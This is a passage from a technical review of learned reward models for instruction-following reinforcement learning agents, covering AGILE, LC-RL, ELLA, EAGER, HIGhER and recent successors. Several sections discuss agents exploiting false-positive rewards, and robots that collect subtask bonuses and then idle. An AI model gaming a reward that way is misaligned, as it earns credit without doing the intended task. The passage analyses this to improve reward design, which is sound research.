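The problem can begin well before that. An agent that finishes at step 10 and stays put spends 70 per cent of its episode in goal states. If its visits are spread over the possible goal states in the same proportions as the examples, D is 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.59, which still earns a reward. But agents tend to settle on a few solutions, and they lose the reward first for the ones they use most. If the agent visits a goal state twice as often as those proportions imply, D is 1/(1 + 1.4), or about 0.42, and that state no longer earns a reward.

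Bahdanau and colleagues recognised this flaw and used a simple filter against it. They rank the agent's states by the classifier's current score, throw away the highest, and use only the lowest ρ percent as negatives. With ρ = 25 per cent, filling the 128 negative places in a batch of 256 means drawing 512 states and discarding the top 384. (The published pseudocode divides by 1 − ρ where it needs ρ, so an exact copy would produce only about 43 negatives.)

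The best value of ρ was 25 per cent. The agent learned faster at first with larger values, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. Without any filter, the classifier failed to learn a usable reward. A value near 25 per cent makes sense if a trained agent needs seven or eight of its 30 steps to finish, because the other three quarters of its states are then goal states.

The filter discards the highest-scored states, which include the agent's successes but also near misses and any false positives the agent has learned to exploit. Losing the near misses and false positives weakens the correction that joint training is supposed to provide. The damage was small in GridLU, since the classifier's accuracy peaked at 99.5 per cent with ρ at 25 per cent.

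The errors that Bahdanau and colleagues measured do not quite match their explanation of the flaw. If successes are used as negative examples, the classifier should start to reject goal states, producing false negatives. But false negatives stayed below 3 per cent of rewards throughout, while false positives increased when ρ was too large. One possible reason is that an agent that mostly succeeds supplies few failed states. The scores of goal states would then sink towards 0.5 without crossing it, and the classifier would have too few examples of other states to learn to reject them.

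### Results in the grid world

The first set of tasks, GridLU-Relations, had a handwritten checker, which allowed a comparison with agents trained on the ground-truth reward. Each of its 990 instructions asks for a spatial relation, such as a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent receives the instruction as a formal expression that begins NorthFrom(Color('red', …)) rather than as an English sentence. In most experiments, the networks consisted of small modules, one per word, connected in the order the expression gives.

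AGILE succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes. An agent with the same learning algorithm and the ground-truth reward learned more slowly. It caught up only when Bahdanau and colleagues also trained it to predict from recent states whether a reward was about to arrive, and it then reached 99.9 per cent. AGILE's success rate was 97.5 per cent when it used a network that takes the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols.

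In another test, AGILE did as well on the tenth of the instructions withheld from training as it did on the rest. This is a success, but the modules made it easier, because a new instruction only connects familiar modules in a new way. Those connections also depend on the instruction's structure being worked out in advance, and free-form English doesn't come with that structure.

The number of examples matters more for practical use. With 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time. It needed about 130,000 for its best performance. These results use the highest success rate at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance. A program can quickly generate that many goal states for a small grid, but people could not label that many photographs nearly as fast.

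Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was useful apart from the agent it had trained with. They made red squares immovable, which left nearly all the instructions possible but ruled out some of the usual solutions. The agent's success rate on instructions that mentioned a red square dropped from 98 to 52 per cent. They then froze the classifier and trained the agent on its rewards in the changed world, which raised the success rate to 69.3 per cent. The agent could therefore learn new behaviour from the classifier without new examples. But this was an easy test for the classifier, because a red circle above a blue square looks the same whether or not red squares can move.

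The second set of tasks, GridLU-Arrangements, had no hand-written checker. Its 36 instructions name a shape such as a line, a circle or a snake, in some cases with a colour. Together they have about 390 million correct goal states, of which the classifier saw 100,000. A person judged the final state of 200 episodes and found the right arrangement in 58 per cent. The agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but 24 per cent of the time when there were four more blocks of another colour, usually because the extra blocks got in the way and it could not recover.

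With no ground-truth reward, there was also no reliable way to choose which of the ten training runs to test. Bahdanau and colleagues picked the one whose agent earned the most reward from its classifier. An agent that had found a state its classifier wrongly rewarded would also score well by that measure, so human judgement was essential here, and a system without a checker will need it for model selection too.

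### Whether early mistakes help

Surprisingly, AGILE learned faster than the same algorithm with a perfect reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the classifier's early mistakes acted as a curriculum. In the first 20 million steps, the false positive rate was 20 to 50 per cent, depending on ρ, so the agent got rewards easily at first. Rewards became rarer as the classifier improved, but by then the agent had partly learned the task.

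This could work if the classifier's mistakes still reward progress towards the goal. A classifier that accepts a red circle anywhere near a blue square rewards the agent for bringing the two together, much as a shaping reward would. One that accepts any grid with the agent in the top corner only teaches it to go to the corner. Knowing which kind of mistake the early false positives resembled would help show whether this explanation is right, but the paper gives only their overall rate.

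The evidence for the hypothesis is that the false positives and the fast learning occurred in the same runs. Bahdanau and colleagues did not add false positives to the ground-truth reward, or remove them from AGILE's, to see whether the learning speed changed. Their other results give the hypothesis little support. Larger values of ρ made the agent learn faster at first, but they also made the classifier accurate sooner, which suggests that the agent benefited from correct rewards. The agent with the extra prediction task received no false positives and still learned about as fast as AGILE.

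Huang and colleagues later found that false positive rewards harm learning, but this does not rule out a benefit in AGILE, where the classifier keeps training and can stop giving a mistaken reward.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

At about the same time, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, tried another way to learn a reward from instructions and examples. Their method, LC-RL, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which an expert's demonstrations would be near-optimal. It assumes that the expert follows a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations then gives an update to the reward r in the direction

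Σ [d_demo(s, a) − d_opt(s, a)] ∇r(s, a, c).

Here d_demo is how often the demonstrations take action a in state s, and d_opt is how often the best policy for the current reward does so. The reward rises for actions that the demonstrations take more often than this policy in a given state, and falls for those they take less often.

Here too, the policy's own behaviour counts against the reward, but matching the demonstrations has a different effect: the two terms cancel and the reward stops changing. In AGILE, a match drives the classifier's output to 0.5, which removes the reward that produced the match.

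The price is that each update requires the best policy for the current reward. Fu and colleagues computed it exactly, which meant dividing simulated houses into grids and giving the algorithm a full map during training. Their 1,413 tasks took the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", with ten demonstrations each. They kept some tasks and some whole houses for testing, and compared LC-RL with several alternatives, including AGILE with ρ at 25 per cent:

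| Method | Success on training tasks (%) | New tasks, same houses (%) | New houses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the optimal policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward fitted to the ground truth | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

AGILE's poor result is weak evidence about its classifier, because AGILE had to learn by trial and error while LC-RL used a map, and AGILE never solved a "move X to Y" task. A fairer comparison is between LC-RL and the version of GAIL that also used the map. That version did as well as LC-RL in training and nearly as well on new tasks, but fell behind in new houses. This supports Fu and colleagues' criticism that using such a classifier as a reward doesn't guarantee the right behaviour somewhere new.

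LC-RL's reward was hard to use without a map, though. With DQN, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, success in new houses was 8.0 per cent. Even the reward fitted to the ground truth gave only 9.2 per cent, so most of the difficulty was in finding the goal. Fu and colleagues then added potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential, which should make the search easy. Success rose to 57.5 per cent with the fitted reward, but only to 14.9 per cent with LC-RL's. They attribute LC-RL's low score to small random bumps in the learned reward. These don't affect an exact planner, because the reward at the goal is much larger, but an agent that has not yet found the goal has only the bumps to follow.

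In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) returned to training the reward and policy against each other, using written navigation instructions in Room-2-Room. They also relabelled trajectories with generated goals to help both the reward and the policy generalise.

### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

A more principled answer to AGILE's flaw came from Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. They point out that the agent's states are a mixture of successes and failures, so the classifier should treat them as unlabelled. If a fraction η of them are successes, the penalty for the failures alone is

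(1 − η) E_failures[−log(1 − D)] = E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η E_successes[−log(1 − D)].

The examples give an estimate of the last term. Subtracting it removes, on average, the penalty that the hidden successes would otherwise add. With the right η, the ideal score for a goal state is 1, however often the agent visits it. Large networks can overfit until the difference becomes negative, so Xu and Denil also set a minimum value for it.

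They tested this with a simulated robot arm and one task per classifier, without instructions. On a lifting task, the ordinary GAIL classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on, but as the agent improved, it increasingly rejected other demonstrations by the same expert. The corrected classifier accepted both sets, and the agent trained with it learned faster and reached near-expert performance.

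Unlike AGILE's filter, this correction doesn't rely on the classifier's ranking to decide which states to leave out, but it still needs a guess at how often the agent succeeds. Xu and Denil fixed η at 0.5, although the true value rises during training. The classifier labelled nearly everything a failure when they set η too low, and nearly everything a success when they set it too high. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same correction, also with η at 0.5.

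### The same flaw in recent systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also train the reward classifier alongside the policy. They have the same flaw when their labels record who produced the behaviour instead of whether it succeeded.

The clearest case involves language models that answer questions. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) first trained a critic to classify single answers as an expert's or the model's own. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic's task became impossible. They note that the critic can only guess against an optimal policy, and they observed unstable training. In their final method, the critic compares an expert answer with a model answer and can declare a tie, which earns both the critic and the model a set reward. When the two answers are equally good, the reward is then stable instead of random.

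*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AGILE because its classifiers take an instruction. It trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One classifier compares expert actions with the policy's own and labels all the policy's actions negative, so the flaw remains. A second uses expert data with swapped instructions or actions. When both are swapped, the new pair may be correct, so Kondoh and colleagues treat it as unlabelled and apply the same type of correction as Xu and Denil.

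The flaw probably does less damage here than in AGILE, because the policy learns only from recorded expert actions and the reward determines how much weight each one gets. If the first classifier's output falls to 0.5 everywhere, it stops favouring some expert actions over others. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar robot tasks, the policy's average success rate was 41 per cent with objects in new positions, compared with 27 per cent for the strongest baseline, and 41 per cent with changed tasks, compared with 25 per cent. When the objects themselves changed, it was 81 per cent, below the baseline's 86 per cent.

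*TAD* (2026) trains a student robot policy to produce states like a teacher's. Its reward, log D − log(1 − D), is zero at D = 0.5, so it also vanishes when the student matches the teacher. The paper says this reward measures "teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". A vanishing reward matters less for a student that only has to copy its teacher.

People can confirm successes on real robots, but they miss some. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) update a separate success classifier for each task during training. They label frames that an operator confirms as positives and all others as provisional negatives, and acknowledge that the negatives will include some real successes. They accept this bias because a false positive can end an episode early and corrupt later training. To limit sudden changes, they deploy an update only if it passes an accuracy test on held-out frames,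 and then move the classifier only a tenth of the way towards it.

Updating the classifier helped when the scene changed. At the end of training on a candy-pushing task, the updated classifier agreed with about 96 per cent of the operator's labels, compared with 46 per cent for a fixed one. Those labels contain the same missed successes, so agreement with them does not exactly measure accuracy. The robot's success rates are better evidence. Without the updates, it succeeded 70 per cent of the time at pushing candy and 47 per cent at stowing a medicine box. The full system reached 93 and 73 per cent in the main evaluation, though each figure comes from a single selected policy.

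The flaw is easy to avoid if the environment can report whether an episode succeeded. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes a method that retrains its classifier after every episode but counts successful episodes as positive examples. The method then clips the classifier's output to a fixed range and adds it to the ground-truth reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, according to a theorem in the paper. However, this gives up AGILE's main advantage, which was that it needed no success checker.

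If the negatives include none of the agent's behaviour, the classifier cannot learn from the agent's new failures. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that even training on only the latest outputs lets a classifier forget failures that the policy could still repeat, and recommends keeping a pool of older ones. *PAKT* (2026) instead freezes the classifier before the robot starts to learn. Its roughly 3,000 negative images deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted. Freezing the classifier prevents successes from entering the negatives by mistake while the robot learns, but if the robot finds a false positive that the images do not cover, the classifier will keep rewarding it. Many systems that use pretrained models to judge success have the same weakness.

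## Rewarding completed subtasks (ELLA, 2021)

AGILE's classifier needed about 130,000 examples to learn to recognise finished tasks, even in a five-by-five grid. A single step is easier to recognise. For example, an agent told to "put the red ball next to the blue box" has to go to the red ball first, and whether it has got there doesn't depend on the rest of the instruction. ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction), by Mirchandani and colleagues, keeps the ground-truth reward for the whole instruction and adds a bonus whenever the agent completes a simpler instruction that helps with it.

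ELLA needs two classifiers to reward completed subtasks. The termination classifier takes a simple instruction and the current state, and outputs whether the agent has completed the instruction. The relevance classifier takes a simple instruction and a larger one, and outputs whether the simple one helps to carry out the larger one.

### Recognising a finished subtask

The experiments use BabyAI, a platform that generates rooms of coloured balls, boxes and keys, along with instructions in a small artificial subset of English. The agent sees only the cells near it. The single-room task has 306 instructions of the form "put X next to Y" and 36 simple ones of the form "go to X". The simple instructions don't have to cover every step of the full task. After going to the red ball, for example, the agent must learn on its own to pick the ball up and put it down in the right place.

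To get training examples, Mirchandani and colleagues ran BabyAI's built-in expert program on 15,000 episodes with simple instructions. Each positive example pairs the last observation of an episode with its instruction. The negative examples pair that instruction with a random state from the same episode, and the last observation with each of 35 other instructions. The classifier was 99 per cent accurate on a balanced validation set. With 2,000 examples the agent learned just as well, but with 500 it did worse. With 100, the classifier's accuracy was 66 per cent and learning broke down.

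Even at 99 per cent accuracy, the classifier can make many mistakes, because ELLA checks every state against every simple instruction, up to 128 × 36 = 4,608 times in one episode. If 1 per cent of those checks gave a false positive, there would be up to about 46 per episode. The mismatched examples should keep the real rate lower, but the reward still has to work despite some errors.

### Learning which subtasks matter

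Nobody tells ELLA that "go to the red ball" helps with "put the red ball next to the blue box". It works this out from the agent's own successes. Each time the agent completes the full instruction, the termination classifier lists the simple instructions it completed on the way. ELLA stores this list, and after each later success it keeps only the entries that appear again:

| Successful episode | Simple instructions completed | Stored after the episode |
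|---|---|---|
| First | go to the red ball, the green key, the blue box | red ball, green key, blue box |
| Second | go to the red ball, the blue box, the purple ball | red ball, blue box |
| Third | go to the red ball | red ball |

Going to the green key is excluded because the task didn't require it. Going to the blue box is excluded too, because an agent carrying the ball can put it down beside the box without standing in front of the box.

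ELLA trains the relevance classifier on the stored lists, labeling simple instructions on the list as relevant and all others as irrelevant. The classifier takes the words of both instructions as input, so what it learns about red balls can carry over to an instruction about green keys that the agent has never completed. There are no labels until the agent first succeeds, so ELLA starts with a classifier trained to mark everything as relevant. The agent therefore gets a bonus at first for going to any object.

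Taking the intersection removes most false positives, because they are unlikely to recur in every success. False negatives are harder to undo. If the termination classifier misses the visit to the red ball in one successful episode, that entry is removed from the list. It can return only if the list becomes empty, when ELLA stores the latest list instead. A subtask that the classifier misses in 1 per cent of successes has only a 61 per cent chance of staying on the list through 50 successes. This seems to matter little in practice, perhaps because correct labels for similar instructions outnumber the wrong ones. When Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the learned relevance classifier with a perfect one, the agent did slightly better on three of four tasks and about the same on the other.

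### Cancelling the bonuses

ELLA gives the agent a bonus λ the first time it completes each relevant simple instruction in an episode. Giving the bonus only once per instruction prevents the loops that trapped the bicycle agent. If the agent completes several instructions at the same step, it receives only one λ.

If the episode ends in success at step N, ELLA takes the bonuses back. Let T be the set of steps at which it paid one. The final reward becomes

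r'_N = r_N − Σ_{t in T} γ^(t−N) λ.

The power of γ accounts for the delay. A bonus at step t added γ^t λ to the discounted return. The matching deduction arrives at step N, where it is worth γ^N × γ^(t−N) λ = γ^t λ, exactly the same amount. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.25, for example, a bonus at step 10 of a 30-step episode costs the agent 0.25 × 0.99^(−20) ≈ 0.31 at the end. Every successful episode therefore keeps its original return, γ^N r_N. (The published pseudocode counts any step with a positive reward as a bonus step. That always includes the last one, so an exact copy would usually deduct one λ too many.)

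Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Cancelling those as well would make every failure worth zero, and an agent that has never succeeded would have less to learn from. But the bonuses must not make failure more attractive than success. A failed episode can collect at most |G_l| λ, where |G_l| is the number of simple instructions. A success at the last permitted step, H, is worth γ^H r_H. It is therefore enough to choose

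λ < γ^H r_H / |G_l|.

In the single-room task, H is 128 and |G_l| is 36. BabyAI gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/H for success at step t, and Mirchandani and colleagues multiply this by 20, so r_H is 20 × 0.1 = 2. Since 0.99^128 is about 0.276, the limit is 0.276 × 2 / 36 ≈ 0.015.

A bonus that small barely sped up learning. But if an optimal policy needs at most 40 steps, the reward at that point is about 14.4, and the limit rises to 0.669 × 14.4 / 36 ≈ 0.27. Mirchandani and colleagues used 0.25 for this task, which worked well. Values of 3 or more distracted the agent from the instruction and made learning unstable.

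For two larger tasks, Mirchandani and colleagues used a bonus of 0.5 per subtask, which exceeds the formula's limit at any horizon. These tasks have at least 42 simple instructions, so the bonuses could total at least 21, while the highest possible reward is 20. A bonus of 0.5 is safe only if a single maze offers far fewer subtasks than the full list, an assumption they allow for when estimating the limit.

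### What classifier errors can change

The cancellation works even if the agent didn't earn its bonuses. If the termination classifier mistakes a green ball for the red one, the agent gains λ and loses the same discounted amount when it succeeds. In a failed episode, the bonuses total at most 36λ, even if the classifier fires for all 36 instructions. If λ is below the strict limit, no mistake by either classifier can give a failed episode a higher return than a successful one.

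The larger setting of 0.5 lacks this protection because it depends on how many subtasks a maze actually contains, and a false positive for an absent object adds one that isn't there.

As with any shaping reward, errors can still slow the agent down before its first success, because it will practise whatever triggers the false bonuses.

### When success is uncertain

Mirchandani and colleagues prove policy invariance in an appendix, for states from which the agent can still complete the task in time. They give the optimal policy a value of γ^k R_max, the return for succeeding in exactly k steps, which assumes that success is certain. They then compare an episode that succeeds with one that fails, rather than two policies that each succeed some of the time.

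Suppose every success is worth 1. Policy A succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes and collects no bonuses when it fails. Policy B succeeds in 89 per cent, but always picks up bonuses worth 0.2 first. These satisfy the condition, since 0.2 is less than 1. ELLA cancels B's bonuses when it succeeds but not when it fails, so the two policies are worth

A: 0.90
B: 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.912.

The shaped reward favours B, although A follows the instruction more often. So the invariance claim fails when outcomes are random.

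The damage has a limit, though. Let f_A be the failure rate of the best policy under the original reward, and f_B that of a policy that the shaped reward prefers. If failures collect bonuses worth at most x, then 1 − f_B + x f_B must be at least 1 − f_A, which gives

f_B ≤ f_A / (1 − x).

With x = 0.2, a failure rate of 10 per cent can rise to at most 12.5 per cent. If the best policy never fails, f_B is also zero, as in the proof. But a nonzero failure rate can rise much more when x is close to 1, which ELLA's condition permits.

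BabyAI's actions have predictable effects, but the agent cannot see the whole maze and must often guess where to look. A detour past an extra object might earn the agent a bonus but occasionally use up the time it needed to finish. Cancelling the bonuses in every episode would restore the guarantee but remove the guidance that failed episodes provide.

### Results in six environments

Mirchandani and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and compared ELLA with PPO alone and with LEARN. Each method had three runs per environment:

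| Environment | Example instruction | Number of instructions | Bonuses for | Effect of ELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | put the blue key next to the yellow ball | 306 | going to objects | faster learning |
| PutNext-Maze | put the yellow ball next to a purple key | 1,440 | going to objects | faster learning, with a larger relative gain |
| Unlock-Maze | open the green door | 6 | picking up objects | faster learning |
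| Open&Pick-Maze | open the yellow door and pick up the grey ball | 216 | opening doors, going to objects | faster learning |
| Combo-Maze | pick up the green ball | 1,266 | going to objects | none |
| Sequence-Maze | open the grey door after you put the yellow ball next to a purple key | over 1.5 million | going to objects | marginal gain |

ELLA helps most where the agent would otherwise have to explore a lot without reward. A maze has two rooms, so the object may be far away. In Unlock, the bottleneck is picking up the key that opens the locked door. ELLA rewards the agent for picking up keys and soon learns which key colour goes with which door.

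In Combo, many instructions ask the agent only to open a door or pick up an object. Once the agent reaches the door or object, one more action completes the task, so a bonus for reaching it comes just before the reward for completing the task and adds little.

LEARN was a weak baseline here because its action counts carry little information when the objects move between episodes. It was also trained on the simple instructions and then used to score the longer ones. The comparison with plain PPO is more informative, although three runs are too few to confirm small differences like the one on Sequence.

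Mirchandani and colleagues attribute the weak result on Sequence partly to its relevance labels. With so many instructions, the agent rarely completes the same one twice, so ELLA seldom has a second list to intersect with the first. The stored lists grew longer during training instead of shorter, and the relevance classifier stayed less accurate. But poor labels can't be the main obstacle, because Sequence is also the task on which a perfect relevance classifier did no better than the learned one. A more likely obstacle is that bonuses for going to objects don't depend on the order of the two tasks or on where the agent puts anything down.

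RIDE gives an intrinsic reward for actions that change the agent's internal representation of the state, whatever the instruction. Agents with both ELLA's reward and RIDE's learned Sequence faster than agents with either alone, but in Unlock the combination gave no clear advantage. The limit on λ no longer applies when RIDE is added, because it holds only when the rest of the reward is sparse.

### Paying for answered questions (EAGER, 2022)

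A designer still has to choose ELLA's simple instructions. Rewarding "pick up" works in Unlock because the designer knew that keys mattered. *EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) instead takes the subtasks from the instruction itself by hiding one word at a time. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" yields four questions, such as "put the ___ ball next to the blue box".

A question-answering model reads each question along with everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. It outputs a probability for each possible answer, including "no answer". If the model's top answer is correct, the agent receives λ times the probability of that answer, and the question is removed from the list. An agent that has just picked up the red ball might receive 0.8λ when the model answers "red" with probability 0.8.

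The model learns from 7,500 successful episodes for each of four kinds of task, all produced by BabyAI's expert program. In some episodes the program takes random actions, so the model also learns from clumsy behaviour like an untrained agent's. To discourage guessing, Carta and colleagues also pair episodes with questions about other instructions, for which the correct output is "no answer".

Like ELLA, EAGER cancels its bonuses after a success, but its limit on λ divides by the number of questions instead of the number of simple instructions. With the figures from ELLA's single-room task, four questions would allow a λ of about 0.138, nine times the strict limit for 36 subtasks. EAGER also tests cancellation directly on the single-room task. Agents that kept their bonuses after a success learned faster at first, but then got stuck with a policy that the bonuses had distorted.

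Carta and colleagues claim that training the model on successful episodes prevents reward hacking. They checked a hundred episodes in which the wording alone might give the answer away, and found no case where the model guessed it at the start. But the model tries each question again at every step, and the agent isn't penalised for wrong answers. They also report that once the model began to give answers on the single-room task, it took 4.37 attempts on average to get the first colour and 2.55 to get the first object. Guessing at random among six colours would take between 3.5 and 6 attempts, depending on whether the model repeated wrong guesses, and guessing among three objects would take 2 to 3. Many of the early bonuses may therefore come from lucky guesses. The second colour and object took only 1.69 and 1.25 attempts, so by then the model was clearly using what the agent had done.

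Carta and colleagues ran EAGER, ELLA, RIDE and plain PPO four times each on four tasks. EAGER generally learned at least as fast as ELLA. In Unlock it finished with an average return of 0.890, against 0.877 for ELLA and 0.875 for plain PPO. The paper gives a p-value of about 10^(−31) for the difference between EAGER and ELLA, which is hard to justify with four runs. If the reported standard deviation of 0.011 is the spread between runs, the p-value is closer to 0.09.

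On Sequence, ELLA was ahead early on, when the agent's episodes were too messy for EAGER's question-answering model. After about 650 million steps, EAGER did better on the harder instructions, which include a "put next to" task. Carta and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the agent has to succeed at an instruction before ELLA can learn which subtasks belong to it, whereas EAGER has its questions from the start.

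The drawback is that EAGER needs complete demonstrations of difficult tasks, while ELLA needs only the end states of easy ones. Still, those demonstrations would not have been enough to train the agent directly. Agents trained on the same data by imitation or by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded episodes, never completed a single-room task.

### Subtasks proposed by language models

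A pretrained language model can now supply the list of subtasks. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives one an instruction and a description of the rooms and objects in a simulated home, and the model returns an ordered list of subtasks. A vision-language model then estimates from the robot's last two camera images how far through the list the robot is, as a number between 0 and 1.

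The robot is rewarded only for increases in this estimate above its previous maximum, so the total reward for an episode can't exceed 1. But one false peak can account for most of that total. For the estimates 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, and the real progress at the fourth step earns nothing. Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours after the episode ends, and discard it if it is much higher. The rewards become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0. This filter removes isolated mistakes, but it would keep the steady false estimate produced by a robot that stood in front of a lookalike object for many steps.

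The VLM is too slow to run throughout training, so Yong and colleagues use it for only 200,000 of 50 million steps. During those steps, its rewards train the value function, which predicts the return from each state and helps PPO judge the robot's actions. Afterwards, the robot learns from the ground-truth reward and a bonus for confident action choices. Using the VLM so briefly gives the robot little chance to exploit its errors, but also limits what the subgoals can contribute. The full method raised success rates over earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 5 percentage points on familiar tasks and up to 10 on new ones. When Yong and colleagues tested the parts separately, the VLM mainly helped the robot finish sooner, and the confidence bonus accounted for most of the extra successes.

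Other systems check or reward the proposed subtasks differently. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model write subtasks in a fixed form, such as "Grasp object", and adds a function that measures progress. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a language model's ordering of subgoals for potential-based shaping, under which successful episodes of equal length have equal returns. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (2025) prompts a VLM for a yes-or-no verdict on each subgoal, so the VLM acts much like a termination classifier but isn't trained for the task. The paper uses these verdicts only to evaluate robots, so no policy has been able to learn to exploit the VLM's mistakes.

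In *HIPIF* (2026), the agent is a language model that proposes its own subgoals. Bonuses for completing them would encourage it to choose trivial ones, so the method instead penalises subgoals that don't fit the environment. Even in successful episodes, it penalises a subgoal that ended with a message such as "Nothing happens", whereas ELLA counts a success as evidence for every subtask completed along the way.

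*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how much errors in a learned check reduce performance, because its language model proposes the subtasks but the simulator's code confirms them. Each subtask is rewarded once, and only after the ones it depends on. When packing a lunch, for example, the robot gets no reward for closing the box until the food is inside. On a benchmark of ten long tabletop tasks, these rewards raised the success rates of two robot policies from 90.6 per cent to 96.6 and 96.2 per cent. Rewards from Robometer, a learned model of progress, raised them to 94.2 and 93.0 per cent, which is more than half of that improvement for the first policy and a little under half for the second. Some of the remaining gap may come from the ordering rule, since Robometer's estimates don't enforce an order.

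Rewarding more subtasks can lower an agent's success rate, even with a perfect check for completion. On a set of kitchen tasks, Yin and colleagues measured a success rate of 40.2 per cent with no subtask rewards, 50.4 per cent with an average of five per task, and 37.6 per cent with 52. At the pace of the human demonstrations, the reward is 0.3 for each subtask and 2 for finishing the whole task. Five subtasks therefore add up to 1.5, less than the reward for finishing, but 52 add up to 15.6. A robot can then gain more by completing subtasks reliably than by finishing more often. ELLA's limit on λ addresses this problem. With an average of 14 subtasks per task, capping the total subtask reward raised success from 44.1 to 47.7 per cent. Some of the decline had another cause, because rewarding the same five subtasks at an earlier point in each movement also lowered success, from 50.4 to 47.4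 per cent.

Yin and colleagues also saw robots collect the subtask rewards and then stand idle until time ran out. Their system gives a smaller reward the longer a subtask takes, which discourages delay before the next reward but has no effect once the robot has collected them all.

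## Relabelling failed episodes with an instruction they did fulfil (HIGhER and its successors)

ELLA learns which subtasks matter from successful episodes only, but early in training nearly every episode fails. Hindsight relabelling makes use of some of those failures.

Suppose an agent is told to fetch a red key but brings back a blue ball. The training program stores a second copy of the episode with the instruction "fetch the blue ball" and a reward of 1. The agent now has an example of a successful fetch, even though it has never fetched what it was told to.

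### Why one episode can count for two instructions

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 as hindsight experience replay (HER), for goals such as reaching a given position. HER stores past steps in a replay buffer so that the learning algorithm can reuse them. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes each episode as entering the buffer twice, once with its original goal and once with that goal replaced by a state the agent reached.

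Relabelling works because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to actions, as *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. The same actions would have picked up the blue ball under any instruction. But the instruction did affect which actions the agent chose, so the relabelled episode is off-policy, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes, meaning it comes from a different policy than the one it trains.

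Q-learning can use such data. It estimates Q(s, a, g), the return from taking action a in state s under instruction g and acting optimally afterwards. Each update moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s', a', g),

where s' is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a'. This target doesn't depend on why the agent chose a. With γ = 0.9, the relabelled episode pushes the value of picking up the blue ball towards 1, the value of the step before it towards 0.9, and the one before that towards 0.81.

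The argument is weaker when outcomes are random, because the new instruction depends on how the episode turned out. If a gripper drops half the objects it lifts, the episodes relabelled as "lift the ball" include only those in which it kept hold of the ball, so they make lifting look more reliable than it is.

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the result as an implicit curriculum. Random behaviour can reach the first new goals, and later ones come closer to the intended goals. However, the agent may never reach the intended goals. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, so an agent with very distant goals learns only from its failures.

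### Why sentences are harder than coordinates

HER needs a function that takes a state and returns the goal it achieves. If the goal is to put a block in a certain position, the function returns the block's coordinates. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, describe two difficulties when the goal is a sentence: several instructions can fit the same state, such as "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow", and no known rule converts a state into any of them.

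In the grid world of *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019), every object has a size, a shade, a colour and a type. One object therefore fits 15 descriptions that name at least one of these attributes, not counting ones like "a ball that is not blue". The choice among true descriptions also matters, because "Fetch an object" would be correct for any successful fetch, but the agent would learn nothing about colours from it.

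One solution is to assume a perfect labeller. In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a teacher supplies the descriptions. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses programs instead. Its agent pushes coloured objects around a simulated scene. One program lists the statements that are true of a state, and another checks whether a given statement holds. If a push doesn't satisfy the instruction, the method can replace the instruction with a statement that is true of the new state. The agent gets a reward only if its last action changed the statement from false to true.

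Trained on a random 70 per cent of the 600 instructions, the agent completed about 21.5 instructions per 100-step episode, both on those instructions and on the rest. In a harder test, no training instruction had "red" in its first half, and every test instruction did. The agent completed 8.1 test instructions per episode, compared with 20.1 training instructions. Jiang and colleagues found relabelling critical to good performance, but their labels came from a supervisor and were always correct. They acknowledge that needing this supervisor is a limitation and suggest replacing it with models that caption images and answer questions about them.

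### A relabeller trained on the agent's own successes

HIGhER (Hindsight Generation for Experience Replay) learns to relabel failed episodes without a teacher. When the agent succeeds, the final state matches the instruction, so HIGhER saves the pair and uses it to train an instruction generator, a network that takes a final state and outputs a sentence. Once the generator is good enough, it writes new instructions for failed episodes. The generator reverses the task of AGILE's classifier, which was given the sentence and only had to score it.

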